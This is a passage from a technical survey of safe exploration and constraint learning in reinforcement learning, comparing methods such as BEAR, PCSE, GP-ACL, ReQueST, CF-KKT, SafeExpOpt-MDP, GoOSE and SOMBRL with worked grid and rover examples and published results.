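Using standard confidence intervals, Yue and colleagues turn the inequality into a bound for each state and action. With probability at least 1 − δ, the cost error after N tries is at most

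C(s, a) = min{ b √( ln(36 M N² / δ) / (2N) ), C_max },

where M is the number of state-action pairs and C_max is the highest possible cost. The constant is

b = γ C_max [ R_max (3 + γ) / a_min + 1 − γ ] / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the highest reward per step and a_min is the smallest nonzero reward advantage, ignoring its sign. A constraint is harder to infer if breaking it would gain the expert very little, because small errors can then hide the motive.

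The constant b is very large even for a small problem. For the grid, which has 48 state-action pairs, b is about 3,500 when C_max and R_max are 1, the discount factor is 0.9, a_min = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The robot would have to try a move about 300 million times before the bound fell below its trivial starting value of 1. The formula can guide exploration only with a much smaller constant.

### BEAR and PCSE

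Yue and colleagues propose two ways to use the bound. The first, Bounded Error Aggregate Reduction (BEAR), replaces the task reward with C(s, a) and plans a policy that maximizes this new reward. After following that policy for a few episodes, the agent updates its counts, its estimates and the bound, then plans again. It stops when the largest C(s, a), divided by 1 − γ, is below a chosen tolerance.

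BEAR's bonus is an error bound rather than an information gain, because BEAR has no probabilities for which cells are forbidden and therefore no entropy to reduce. The only thing about a move that affects its bonus is how many times the agent has tried it, so BEAR is a visit-count method that plans ahead. The robot would therefore explore the top row of the grid as thoroughly as the shortcut, even though the top row doesn't help explain why the expert made a detour.

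Policy-Constrained Strategic Exploration (PCSE) uses the same bound for its exploration bonus but considers only policies that meet two conditions. First, a policy's estimated cost can exceed the lowest achievable cost by at most four times the current error plus the cost limit. Second, its estimated task reward must compare well with that of the best policy under the inferred constraint. The second condition directs the agent towards routes that might earn more reward than the expert's, since those are the routes that can reveal a constraint.

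Neither strategy keeps the agent out of forbidden states. BEAR has no cost limit. PCSE limits only the estimated cost, and its first allowance is so large that it excludes no policy. As the allowance shrinks, the agent becomes more careful about constraints it has already inferred, but it still prefers high-reward routes, where undiscovered constraints are likely. Both strategies therefore suit a simulator better than a physical robot.

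The published bounds on the number of samples reflect this difference in focus. BEAR's bound grows with the number of state-action pairs and the inverse square of the tolerance. PCSE's bound is never larger than BEAR's, and can be smaller when the costs of good and bad actions are far apart or the cost limit is tight.

Yue and colleagues compared six exploration strategies on four 7-by-7 grids. The agent could move in eight directions for up to 50 steps, and 5% of its moves failed and sent it in a random direction. Besides BEAR and PCSE, they tested:

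- random actions
- ε-greedy exploration, which acts at random with a probability that falls as 1/√k by iteration k
- an upper-confidence-bound rule
- maximum-entropy exploration, which favours varied actions.

Liu and colleagues present maximum entropy as a main approach to inverse constrained reinforcement learning in deterministic environments. Entropy here measures the randomness in the agent's choice of actions, not uncertainty about the constraint.

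Across five random seeds, PCSE needed the fewest samples, but all six strategies ended with similar performance, possibly because a 49-cell grid is small enough for even random actions to cover.

A separate score measured how well the inferred constraint matched the true one, from −1 to a perfect 1. It levelled off below 1 on two of the four grids, where the agent missed cells that offered the expert no advantage, like cell A in the last row of the table above. Yue and colleagues also ran PCSE in a continuous 5-metre by 5-metre maze, where a density model replaced the visit counts.

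The cost curves describe each agent's learned policy, so they don't show how often the agents entered forbidden cells while gathering evidence. None of the six strategies calculated information gain about the constraint, which leaves open whether doing so would have beaten PCSE's error bound.

### Asking for a particular demonstration

An agent can avoid exploring dangerous places itself by asking the expert for a demonstration there. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) present GP-ACL, a method that chooses the start and goal of each demonstration. Unlike Yue and colleagues, they assume the learner knows the dynamics.

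The expert takes a path that is as short and smooth as the constraint allows, like a string pulled tight around a pillar. The string bends where it touches the pillar, and elsewhere the pillar has no effect on it. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which every locally optimal path must satisfy, express this in equations. They require each point on the path either to lie on the constraint's boundary or to be unaffected by the constraint.

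GP-ACL uses these conditions to find the points where the path touches the boundary. At each point, the unknown constraint function g must equal zero, and the way the path bends shows the direction in which g increases. The method fits a Gaussian process to these values and directions, using them in place of direct safety measurements.

To choose the next demonstration, GP-ACL draws several plausible constraint functions from the Gaussian process. It finds the point on each function's boundary where the posterior variance of g is highest. It then looks for a start and a goal for which the expert's path would touch the boundary at that point.

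For a pillar that bulges towards the path, GP-ACL places the start and goal on opposite sides so that the line between them cuts slightly into the pillar, and the expert has to bend around the edge. If the line passed just outside the pillar, the expert could go straight, and the path would have no touching point to learn from. For a boundary that curves the other way, the method places the start and goal along the direction in which g rises. It doesn't know the shape in advance, so it requests a demonstration of each kind.

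The variance of g at a possible boundary point guides these requests. Like SafeOpt's rule, this criterion favours the point where g is most uncertain and doesn't calculate how much a whole demonstration would reveal about other points. Qiu and colleagues originally define the problem as maximizing the variance summed over every touching point, but solving that directly would require knowing the constraint, which determines the expert's path.

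GP-ACL was tested on a simulated unicycle with a four-dimensional state, a simulated quadcopter with twelve dimensions and a real robot arm with seven joints. It recovered constraints more accurately than a baseline that chose starts and goals at random. On the arm, its map of the obstacle marked fewer safe points as forbidden and missed fewer forbidden points.

### Asking about imagined behaviour

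If an agent asks people only about things it has actually done, it must enter an unsafe state before anyone can label it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoid this by having the agent ask about imagined trajectories. Their method, ReQueST, works in three steps:

1. The agent learns a model of its environment from earlier data, including where episodes begin and how actions change the state.
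2. It uses this model to compose trajectories, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels.
3. After enough rounds of labelling, the agent plans with the learned labels, each of which carries a fixed reward.

ReQueST composes a separate trajectory for each of four aims. The first is to find steps on which the networks disagree about the label. The second is to maximize predicted reward, to expose reward hacking, in which the agent finds behaviour that the learned reward wrongly favours. The third is to minimize predicted reward, which supplies more examples of unsafe states. The fourth is to produce trajectories unlike any that the person has already labelled.

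Reddy and colleagues describe the disagreement score as a proxy for the value of information, or the improvement in the agent's eventual performance. The score is the same ensemble estimate of information gain that Caron and colleagues use for dynamics, applied here to how the person would label a step.

The score reflects more than uncertainty about the constraint, since a step can score as highly when the networks are uncertain whether it is good or neutral as when they are uncertain whether it is neutral or unsafe. The score also averages over the steps of a trajectory as if their labels were independent, so ten nearly identical steps all count in full even if one label would be enough for all of them.

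ReQueST learns a single reward and no separate cost limit, so safety depends on the penalty for unsafe steps being large enough that the reward from good steps can't offset it.

The clearest safety test of ReQueST was a navigation task on a square with a trap in the upper right corner. During training, the agent started in the lower left, close to its goal. In the final test, it started in the upper right and had to get around the trap. Using labels from simulated users, ReQueST learned to classify every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap.

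Two baselines collected labels only for trajectories that the agent had carried out, either by maximizing the learned reward or by moving at random. Neither learned to recognize any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. They had learned to treat moving up and to the right as good even past the goal, where it led toward the trap.

Reddy and colleagues designed this task so that an agent starting in the lower left would rarely see the trap. They also let ReQueST query positions that the agent couldn't reach in a realistic trajectory, which was critical to its success. In Car Racing, a video game in which the agent sees images of the road, realistic trajectories worked best because people would find impossible images hard to label.

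Another baseline also requested labels for imagined behaviour but selected that behaviour at random. It learned more slowly than ReQueST in the navigation task and did significantly worse in Car Racing. Much of ReQueST's advantage in navigation therefore came from being able to request labels for the trap at all, and a smaller part from selecting well what to label.

Learning the environment model can itself be unsafe. In these experiments the agent gathered the data by acting at random, which may take it into unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues suggest reusing the model for many tasks, so that the agent doesn't have to gather new data for each one, or training the model on safe demonstrations and records of past failures. Safe demonstrations alone may not be enough for a complex environment. A model of road images, for example, may be unable to generate a hazard unlike anything in its data,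 whereas a model of positions on a square can easily generate a position inside the trap.

### Learning without unsafe data or further exploration

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) introduces Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), which learns constraints from safe expert demonstrations alone, without labels, exploration or any other further interaction with the environment. The method assumes that the reward is known and differentiable and that the expert is at least locally optimal.

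CF-KKT first fits a dynamics model to the expert's transitions. It then takes a short stretch of a demonstration, adds random noise to the expert's actions and simulates the result. If the altered actions earn more reward than the originals in the same simulation, the method treats the simulated states as evidence of a constraint, as with the shortcut in the grid example.

The comparison adds an estimate of the reward after the stretch ends. Without it, a path with high immediate reward but little later reward could score better than the expert's, and the robot might wrongly infer that the expert avoided that path because of a constraint rather than through good planning.

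Zhang and colleagues prove that this inference is valid under ideal conditions. If every altered step were allowed, the expert could have followed those steps and then continued in the best allowed way, earning a higher total reward. A globally optimal expert has no better allowed option, so at least one altered step must be forbidden. The proof requires the true dynamics and the exact value of every possible continuation. CF-KKT relies on estimates of both, so Zhang and colleagues use the comparison as a practical filter and don't claim that each selected trajectory contains a violation.

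Even in the ideal case, the proof doesn't identify which step is forbidden. CF-KKT trains a neural network to give each selected stretch a constraint value that is positive on average, which attributes the violation to all its steps. On the grid, it would treat both A and B as possibly forbidden even if only one were. Zhang and colleagues justify using the average by reporting that a large share of the states in selected trajectories were actually forbidden.

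A second part of the training applies KKT conditions to the expert's transitions. It penalizes constraints that would forbid what the expert did and discourages the network from placing every expert state far from the constraint boundary. Zhang and colleagues apply the conditions to each transition separately because enforcing them across a whole trajectory made training unstable.

Experiments on four two-dimensional mazes compared CF-KKT with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also needs data from policies that may violate the constraint. The score was the area shared by the predicted and true forbidden regions, divided by the area of their union. CF-KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE 0.425. For every method, the test counted the 15% of positions with the highest constraint scores as forbidden, so it mainly compared where the methods placed the constraint, not whether they forbade the right amount.

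A planner then used the learned constraints to steer towards a goal. On the maze with a circular obstacle, it spent 8.0% of its time in forbidden areas with CF-KKT, 14.0% with ICSDICE and none with the true constraint. On the zigzag maze, the figures were 9.3%, 20.9% and 6.0%. The planner entered forbidden areas there even with the true constraint because the controller clipped corners.

In five simulated robot tasks, CF-KKT learned each constraint from 50,000 expert transitions, while ICSDICE received those and 200,000 more that could include violations. CF-KKT reduced average violations by between 34.6% and 96.8%. In BlockedAnt, a task with a four-legged robot, the task reward rose slightly and violations fell from 82.3 to 15.3 steps per 1,000-step episode, so learning from safe data did not eliminate them.

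One demonstration can be enough when the form of the constraint is known. For a running robot that had to stay above −3.0 along one axis, a related method inferred a limit of −2.98 from a single expert trajectory. On BlockedAnt, which had the same limit, it inferred −2.05, which is too strict by almost a full unit. ICSDICE inferred −3.99 there, an error of about the same size that would let the robot enter the forbidden region. Zhang and colleagues link their own error to demonstrations that fit the optimality conditions less well.

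All the methods in these comparisons learned from fixed data, so the results don't show how CF-KKT compares with an agent that explores with PCSE. CF-KKT perturbs the expert's actions at random and, because it has no measure of its own uncertainty, can't choose the most informative changes. A shortcut that leaves the expert's path for a long stretch is hard to find by adding noise to a few actions, and the dynamics model has no data from most of that stretch. Zhang and colleagues list the model's accuracy away from the demonstrations as a limitation and propose adding uncertainty about the dynamics and reward in future work.

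## Which constraints are worth learning for the task

BEAR would explore the irrelevant top row of its grid as thoroughly as the shortcut. An information-gain bonus has a similar weakness, because it doesn't depend on whether knowing the constraint could increase the agent's reward.

### The value of trying the shortcut

Consider again the shortcut cell, which is forbidden with probability p and reveals its status when the robot enters. Suppose that each permitted pass saves 1 unit of task reward, while a forbidden entry saves nothing and costs 5. The robot will have N chances to use the cell. If the cell is allowed, the robot saves N in total. If not, it pays 5 once and stays away afterwards. Trying the cell is therefore worth

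(1 − p)N − 5p.

| Probability that the cell is forbidden | Possible passes (N) | Information gain (bits) | Value of trying the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 1 | +7.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.469 | +3.1 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.469 | −2.5 |

At p = 0.5 the robot gains 1 bit whether N is 20 or 4, but it should try the cell only if it expects more than five passes. With four passes left, it does better to try a cell that is probably allowed, even though it would learn less than half as much.

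*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) defines the value of information as the increase in the best policy's expected return due to what the agent has learned. Information that can't raise the return has a value of zero, however many bits it contains. This value is separate from any penalty the agent risks to get the information. Suppose p = 0.5 and a camera could show the robot the cell's status without the robot having to enter. With 20 passes left, the robot would have entered anyway, so the camera saves it an expected penalty of 2.5. With four passes left, it would have stayed out, and the camera lets it use the cell if the cell is allowed, which is worth 2 on average. The information is valuable in both cases, but with four passes left it doesn't justify the risk of entering.

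### Why an ideal planner needs no bonus

At p = 0.5, the first entry has an expected payoff of 0.5 − 2.5 = −2. A robot that judged each pass separately would never enter. But the robot also learns from the first entry what to do on later passes. With N = 20, the other 19 passes add 9.5 on average, which gives the total of 7.5. With N = 4, the other 3 passes add only 1.5.

An ideal Bayesian planner makes this calculation for every action. It treats its belief as part of the state, so each action leads to a new belief as well as a new position. It then maximizes expected reward over the whole horizon. As Asmuth and Littman (2012) explain in *Learning is planning*, optimal behaviour defined this way already includes gathering information, so adding a bonus could only distort the planner's choices. For example, a bonus of 3 per bit would send the robot into the cell at N = 4, where it loses 0.5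 on average.

The planner also explores less when it discounts future rewards more heavily, as *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) points out. If the robot could use the cell at every step forever, a discount factor of 0.9 would make an allowed cell worth 10, and trying it at p = 0.5 would be worth 2.5. At a discount factor of 0.5, an allowed cell would be worth only 2, and trying it would lose 1.5.

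Exact planning of this kind is rarely possible because there are too many beliefs to consider. If the robot can know that a cell is allowed, know that it is forbidden or not have tried it yet, 30 independent cells give about 206 trillion combinations, before counting the robot's position. In an example from *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the number of reachable combinations of state and belief is 4 to the power of the planning depth, which exceeds a million at depth 10. Planning is even harder with beliefs about continuous quantities, because the planner has to average over the full posterior at every step it looks ahead. Most planners that *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reviews therefore rely on heuristics or approximations.

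An exploration bonus can stand in for this planning and takes less computation. For example, *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) proposes a bonus proportional to the square root of the posterior variance, and argues that changing the reward can greatly alter behaviour with little extra computation. But a bonus based only on uncertainty does not account for the number of passes or the size of the penalty.

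### The critical part of a constraint

Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, argue that an agent may not need a bonus to learn the part of a constraint that matters. Their agent has a nominal policy, which it would follow without the constraint. In each state, it takes the action closest to the nominal one among those its estimated constraint allows. An action is viable if the agent can still avoid failure forever after taking it.

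Suppose the nominal action is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 0.8, and every action above 0.4 eventually leads to failure. The best viable action is then 0.4, which is 0.1 away from the nominal action. Unviable actions up to 0.6 are at least as close, so the constraint has to exclude them. They form the critical set for this state. The constraint can wrongly allow actions above 0.6 or wrongly forbid actions below 0.4 without any effect, because the agent would always choose 0.4 first.

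Massiani and colleagues prove that any estimated constraint that allows the best viable actions produces the same behaviour as the true constraint if and only if it excludes the whole critical set.

They then argue that a greedy agent will find the critical set by itself. As long as the estimate allows a critical action, the agent prefers that action to the best viable one, so it keeps trying critical actions, and failing, until it has learned to exclude them. This argument is informal, and the theorem describes a sufficient constraint but doesn't prove that a greedy agent will learn one.

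Their example is a simulated hovership whose state and action are each a single number. The agent started with a cautious estimate of the constraint and learned for 20 episodes of at most ten steps. It entered the failure set four times, last in episode 15, and restarted after each failure. Its final actions differed from the best viable ones by 2% of the action range on average and by at most 10%, even though its estimated constraint covered 43% less than the full set of viable state-action pairs.

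When Massiani and colleagues replaced the nominal policy with random actions, the critical set grew to include every action that leads from a viable state to eventual failure. This made more of the constraint relevant, so the agent learned more of it. After a similar number of steps, its estimate fell short of the full viable set by only 9%.

### When greedy behaviour gets stuck

A greedy agent can behave very differently if it must stay inside a pessimistic safe set. Suppose a rover earns a reward of 1 per step near its base and could earn 10 per step at a site beyond a slope it hasn't certified as safe. It could certify the slope by taking readings from the far edge of its safe set, but it earns nothing there. A rover that maximizes reward within its safe set stays near the base, and its uncertainty about the slope never falls.

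As and colleagues argue for rewarding the agent separately for expanding the safe set, because the best policy may lie outside the initial set and the usual methods of exploring for reward don't address this. Those methods include optimism and Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one plausible model at random and acts as if it were true. Wendl and colleagues add that the data needed to expand the safe set may come from regions where the agent's model predicts low reward.

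Whether greedy behaviour is enough depends mainly on whether the agent may fail while it learns. If an estimated constraint allows a harmful action that the agent prefers, the agent takes it, fails and corrects the estimate. If the estimate forbids a harmless action, the agent avoids it and may never discover the mistake. Massiani and colleagues allow failures, and their theorem assumes that the estimate already allows the best viable actions. A pessimistic safe set avoids most failures by forbidding many harmless actions, so something has to make the agent check whether those actions are safe.

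A greedy agent can still expand a pessimistic safe set by accident if its search for reward takes it to the right part of the set's edge. ActSafe's greedy variant did worse when rewards were sparse, which makes such accidents less likely, but that comparison didn't isolate the effect of expansion.

Three methods focus the agent's exploration on the parts of the constraint boundary that could affect its reward, so it doesn't have to map the whole boundary.

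### Rewarding what a safe answer could be worth

Wachi, Sui and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes*, present SafeExpOpt-MDP for an agent that knows where each move leads but knows neither the rewards nor the safety values. It models both with Gaussian processes and classifies each state as safe, unsafe or uncertain. It then solves two planning problems. The optimistic one treats uncertain states as safe and gives a value Ĵ, while the pessimistic one treats them as unsafe and gives a value J̄. The agent moves to the safe state that maximizes

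J̄ + η(Ĵ − J̄).

Suppose the pessimistic and optimistic values are 10 and 12 at the rover's base, and 8 and 30 at the edge of its safe set. With η = 0.5, the scores are 11 and 19, so the rover goes to the edge. With η = 0, it would stay at the base.

Wachi and colleagues call the difference Ĵ − J̄ an information gain criterion, but it is an amount of reward and involves no entropy. Unlike entropy, it depends on how many passes remain. For the shortcut cell, it is 20 when 20 passes remain and 4 when 4 remain. However, it is the same for any cell that counts as uncertain, whether the cell is probably safe or probably forbidden. It also doesn't measure whether a reading at the edge would reveal anything about the states beyond it.

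In 100 random 30-by-30 grids, SafeExpOpt-MDP earned 77% of the reward available to an agent that knew everything from the start. Moldovan and Abbeel's method earned 74%, and SafeMDP, which explores without regard to reward, earned 70%. These differences are small relative to the reported spread of about 20 percentage points. SafeExpOpt-MDP also explored the least, covering 7.4% of the grid, compared with 8.6% for Moldovan and Abbeel's method and 10.6% for SafeMDP.

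On two maps of Mars, where the rover earned 1 per step inside a region of scientific interest, the differences were larger.

| Total reward | 40 by 30 metres | 1.75 by 1.75 kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 36 | 67 |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | 29 | 45 |
| SafeMDP | 5 | 0 |
| Safety values known in advance | 48 | 78 |
| Safety values and rewards known in advance | 63 | 458 |

On the larger map, knowing every safety value in advance would have added only 11 to the reward of SafeExpOpt-MDP. Also knowing where the region was would have added another 380. The rover lost far more reward by not knowing where to go than by not knowing which slopes were safe.

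### Stopping the search for safety early

SafeExpOpt-MDP does not guarantee near-optimal reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* introduces SNO-MDP, a two-stage algorithm with this guarantee. The agent first expands its safe set in the same way as SafeMDP, then maximizes reward within the certified region. In the basic version of SNO-MDP, the first stage ends only when the agent knows the safety value of every expander to within a chosen accuracy, which can use up much of the time available for earning reward.

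A test called ES² (Early Stopping of Exploration of Safety) ends the first stage sooner. To favor leaving the certified region as much as the evidence allows, it treats every state that could still be safe as safe and assigns it the upper bound on its reward, while certified states get their lower bounds. The agent then computes the best policy under these assumptions. If that policy never leaves the certified region, further exploration can't help, and the agent stops expanding the region.

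For example, suppose the agent expects a reward of between 5 and 7 per step inside the certified region and between 2 and 4 outside it. Even the lowest reward inside is higher than the highest outside, so the agent can stop exploring. If the reward outside might be as high as 7, it has to continue. With high probability, an agent that stops by this test still comes close to the best reward in the region it could have certified.

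ES² can be slow to stop because it doesn't account for the probability that an uncertain state is safe. A variant called P-ES² multiplies the value of entering the state by that probability. If the probability is 0.6, the possible reward of 7 counts as 4.2 and any later rewards are also multiplied by 0.6, so the agent in the example would now stop. P-ES² gives up the guarantee of near-optimal reward, but both tests leave the safety guarantee intact.

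On a 40-by-30 map of Mars with a random, smooth reward, SNO-MDP earned 49% of the reward of an agent that knew everything in advance. Adding a test for stopping exploration early raised this to 78% with ES² and 81% with P-ES². SafeExpOpt-MDP earned 59% and SafeMDP 34%. None of the agents took an unsafe action. SNO-MDP beat SafeExpOpt-MDP only when it stopped exploring early, so its advantage on this map came from the stopping test rather than from separating the two stages.

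In a second experiment on random grids, SafeExpOpt-MDP sometimes ended up in a mediocre region because its safe set had expanded too little, even though the agent's objective favoured states that might lead to more reward. As and colleagues describe the same problem.

### Checking only what the task asks for

ES² determines when to stop expanding the safe set, but until then the agent expands it in every direction. GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration) also determines the direction. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) present it in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* as an add-on to any method that pursues a task without regard to safety, such as a route planner or an optimizer that proposes the next controller setting to test.

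The add-on works as follows:

1. The task method proposes a point, which can be any point that might still turn out to be safe.
2. If GoOSE has already certified the point, the agent tries it.
3. If not, GoOSE ranks the uncertain points by how useful they would be for reaching the proposal, for instance by the length of the best route through them. It then finds safe points where a high reading could immediately certify one of the top-ranked points, and measures the most uncertain of these.
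4. It repeats the third step until it has certified the proposal or ruled it out. If it rules the proposal out, the task method has to propose something else.

The width of the confidence interval at the measured point still guides each measurement. Turchetta and colleagues suggest mutual information as one way to rank the uncertain points, but used simpler rankings based on routes in their tests. If every uncertain point has the same rank, GoOSE chooses its measurements just as SafeMDP does.

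GoOSE investigates the shortcut only if a planner proposes a route through it, so it never takes readings of irrelevant cells. But it doesn't weigh the number of readings it needs against their benefit. A planner would propose the shortcut whether four passes or 20 remained, and GoOSE would investigate it just as thoroughly in either case.

With probability at least 1 − δ, GoOSE never violates the constraint. In the worst case, it may need as many safety measurements as a method that explores the whole safe region, but it makes them only if the task requires them.

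Turchetta and colleagues first tested GoOSE on SafeOpt's optimization problem, using the same function for the objective and the constraint. GoOSE approached the optimum faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt, especially in two dimensions, where the boundary contains more irrelevant points. The shared function probably helped GoOSE, because it gave points on the safety boundary the lowest permitted values.

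In 800 random grids, GoOSE needed about 2.5 times fewer samples than SafeMDP to find a safe path to a goal. The next table gives average results for 64 start-goal pairs on maps of Mars, as percentages of SafeMDP's figures.

| | GoOSE | SafeExpOpt-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Samples before finding a path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the exploration route | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computation time per step | 37.8% | 518% |

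GoOSE needed the fewest samples, but its exploration route was about 18 times as long as SafeExpOpt-MDP's. A rover with a small battery might therefore do better with SafeExpOpt-MDP, although that method isn't guaranteed to find a path when one exists. Turchetta and colleagues suggest ranking distant points lower to reduce GoOSE's travel. None of these methods is best by every measure, and a reading, a metre of driving and a second of computation can differ greatly in importance.

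### When the task changes

An agent that learns only the part of a constraint relevant to its current task may be unprepared for the next one. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that the critical set changes with the policy, and they leave open how much more data a changing policy would require.

In the earlier example, the agent's estimate could wrongly allow actions above 0.6 and still be good enough for the task, because the nominal action was 0.5. If a new task changes the nominal action to 0.7, the estimate allows it and the agent fails. Nothing in the agent's experience would have revealed the error.

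When the task changes, an agent with a pessimistic safe set is more likely to lose time than to fail. States that were irrelevant to the old task remain uncertified, so the agent can't enter them until it has gathered more evidence. GoOSE gathers that evidence whenever such a state becomes relevant to the new task, and it can reuse all its earlier readings. An agent that stopped exploring because of the ES² test has to run the test again, since the result depended on the old rewards. If it keeps to its old safe set, it will remain safe but may never find the best way to do the new task.

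## Weighting the bonus against the task reward and the penalty

GoOSE and the ES² test use explicit rules to decide when the agent should gather evidence about safety. Many other methods add the task reward, the bonus and the penalty together at each step and let the agent maximize the total:

r(s, a) + η I(s, a) − λ c(s, a).

Here I is the information gain and c is the constraint cost. The penalty multiplier λ sets how many units of task reward one unit of cost cancels out, and the bonus weight η sets how many units of task reward one bit of information is worth. At η = 2, the agent will give up as much as 2 units of reward to gain one bit.

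### When the bonus outbids the penalty

Suppose the shortcut cell offers no task benefit, a forbidden entry has a cost of 1, and λ is 5. Entering reveals whether the cell is forbidden, so the gain is the entropy H(p) and the expected penalty is 5p. The robot enters if

ηH(p) > 5p.

| Probability that the cell is forbidden | Information gain (bits) | Expected penalty | The robot enters if η is above |
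|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.5 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 4.5 | 9.6 |

With η = 2, the robot enters any cell whose estimated probability p of being forbidden is below about 0.38. Entering a cell with p = 0.9 requires nine times the bonus weight needed at p = 0.1, because the expected penalty is nine times as high.

With no task reward at stake, the robot's decision depends only on the ratio η/λ. It enters when this ratio exceeds the expected number of violations per bit, which is 0.21 at p = 0.1 and 0.5 at p = 0.5. Choosing the two weights therefore means deciding how many violations one bit is worth. If a program computes entropy with natural logarithms, the same η gives a bonus 31% smaller, because one bit is 0.693 nats.

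When task reward is included, trying the cell in the earlier example (p = 0.5) is worth +7.5 with 20 passes left but −0.5 with four. A bonus with η = 1 raises the −0.5 to +0.5, so a robot that plans over all its passes enters the cell when it should not.

A robot that looks only one step ahead does need the bonus. It values the first entry at −2 however many passes are left, so it enters only if η is above 2. With η that high, it enters whether four passes are left or 20, so no value of η makes it choose correctly in both cases.

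### When the penalty is still being learned

The right value of λ is often unknown, so an algorithm may learn it during training. The Lagrangian method does this by raising λ whenever the average cost is above the limit d and lowering it whenever the cost is below:

λ ← max( 0, λ + k (average cost − d) ),

where k is a step size. If λ starts at zero, violations are free at first, and even a small bonus is enough to send the agent into forbidden places.

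Suppose d = 0, k = 0.1, and the robot meets one new cell per episode, each with p = 0.5. With η = 1, the robot keeps entering new cells until λ reaches 2, which takes 20 violations because each one raises λ by 0.1. With η = 3, it continues until λ reaches 6, which takes 60 violations. Without a bonus or a task benefit, it would have no reason to enter any of these cells.

If the limit is positive instead, for example d = 0.2 with η = 1, λ rises to about 2 and the robot stops entering. Its cost is then below the limit, so λ falls until entering yields a net gain again. As long as there are new cells, the robot uses its whole cost budget to explore them.

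Starting with a high λ prevents early violations but can also prevent exploration. With d = 0, the average cost is never below the limit, so λ never falls. If λ starts at 10 and η is 1, the robot never enters a cell with p = 0.5.

### Fixed and decaying weights

The simplest way to set η is to keep it constant. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, tested a constant weight on 61 Atari games. Their bonus was random network distillation (RND), which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. In RND, one neural network learns to predict the output of another, whose random weights are fixed. The bonus is the prediction error, which is high in states unlike those the first network has trained on.

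With one weight for all the games, the agent with the bonus had a 49% chance of outscoring an agent trained on task reward alone (95% confidence interval 46% to 52%). The bonus helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, but hurt in James Bond. Chen and colleagues then tried several weights per game on a smaller set of games, but none helped consistently. Making the weighted bonus about as large as the task reward substantially improved the results in James Bond but worsened them in Yars' Revenge.

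A constant weight can also distort the final policy. Suppose one route earns 10, and another earns 9.5 but passes a random display that yields a prediction-error bonus of 1 every time. With η = 1, the agent takes the second route forever. Caron and colleagues warn of this kind of bias and allow for a weight η_t that decays over time. An exact information-gain bonus would fade even with a constant weight, because the agent can learn nothing from the display.

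A decaying weight follows a schedule that the designer chooses in advance. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) uses a straight line over K matches:

η(k) = η_max − (k − 1)/(K − 1) × (η_max − η_min).

The agent, HORIZON, receives a bonus for learning a game's hidden parameters and where its relics are. The bonus is the actual fall in entropy at each step, so HORIZON loses reward whenever an observation leaves it less certain. With five matches, a maximum weight of 1 and a minimum of 0.2, the bonus weights are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

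The schedule lowers η regardless of what the agent has found. Suppose η falls linearly from 2 to 0 over 1,000 episodes, and the shortcut cell has p = 0.1, λ = 5 and no task benefit. The robot will enter the cell only while η is above 1.07, so if it first reaches the cell after about episode 465, it never checks it. Even so, a decaying weight did better than a constant one in Chen and colleagues' Atari tests.

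Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, derive a weight from theory. Their agent learns a model of the dynamics and plans with the model's average prediction, maximizing

E[ Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) + η_n ‖σ_n(s_t, a_t)‖ ],

where σ_n is the model's epistemic uncertainty after n episodes. As in ActSafe, the bonus stands in for information about the dynamics. With η_n = 0, the agent trusts its average model completely, and as η_n grows without limit it ignores the task.

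The weight has to be large enough for the bonus to cover any error in the predicted reward. If the model predicts a reward of 8 for some policy and could be wrong by 3, a bonus of at least 3 makes the total an upper bound on the true reward. Sukhija and colleagues prove that a weight proportional to √Γ is enough to make the agent optimistic in this way about every policy, where Γ is the most information that the data could provide about the dynamics. Since Γ grows with the amount of data, this weight doesn't decay, and the bonus shrinks only because the uncertainty does.

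The total reward lost over N episodes is then at most proportional to Γ^(3/2) √N, so the average loss per episode approaches zero if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/3). SOOPER's bound requires Γ to grow more slowly than N^(1/7), which is a much stricter condition, but SOOPER must also satisfy a cost limit.

Planning with one average model also saves computation. The most efficient earlier optimistic method adds one imaginary control for each dimension of the state. For a simulated humanoid with 21 controls and a 67-dimensional state, the planner would choose 88 numbers at each step instead of 21. On a real remote-controlled car, SOMBRL learned a fast parking manoeuvre in 20 trials and outperformed the previous best method. In practice, Sukhija and colleagues choose the weight empirically, because the theoretical weight depends on constants that a designer seldom knows.

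### Exploring first and pursuing the task afterwards

An agent doesn't need a weight between the bonus and the task reward if it pursues only information at first and only the task later, as ActSafe does. The designer then has to choose when to switch. Sukhija and colleagues compare MaxInfoRL with two such agents, which both ignore the task for the first 25% of training.

If the first stage always takes a fixed share of the run, the total reward lost grows in proportion to the run's length. If the first stage has a fixed length instead, the agent may switch to the second before it has found the best behaviour and then never correct the mistake. The stages alone don't provide safety, so the first stage still needs a penalty or a safe set to keep the robot out of cells that are as likely as not to be forbidden.

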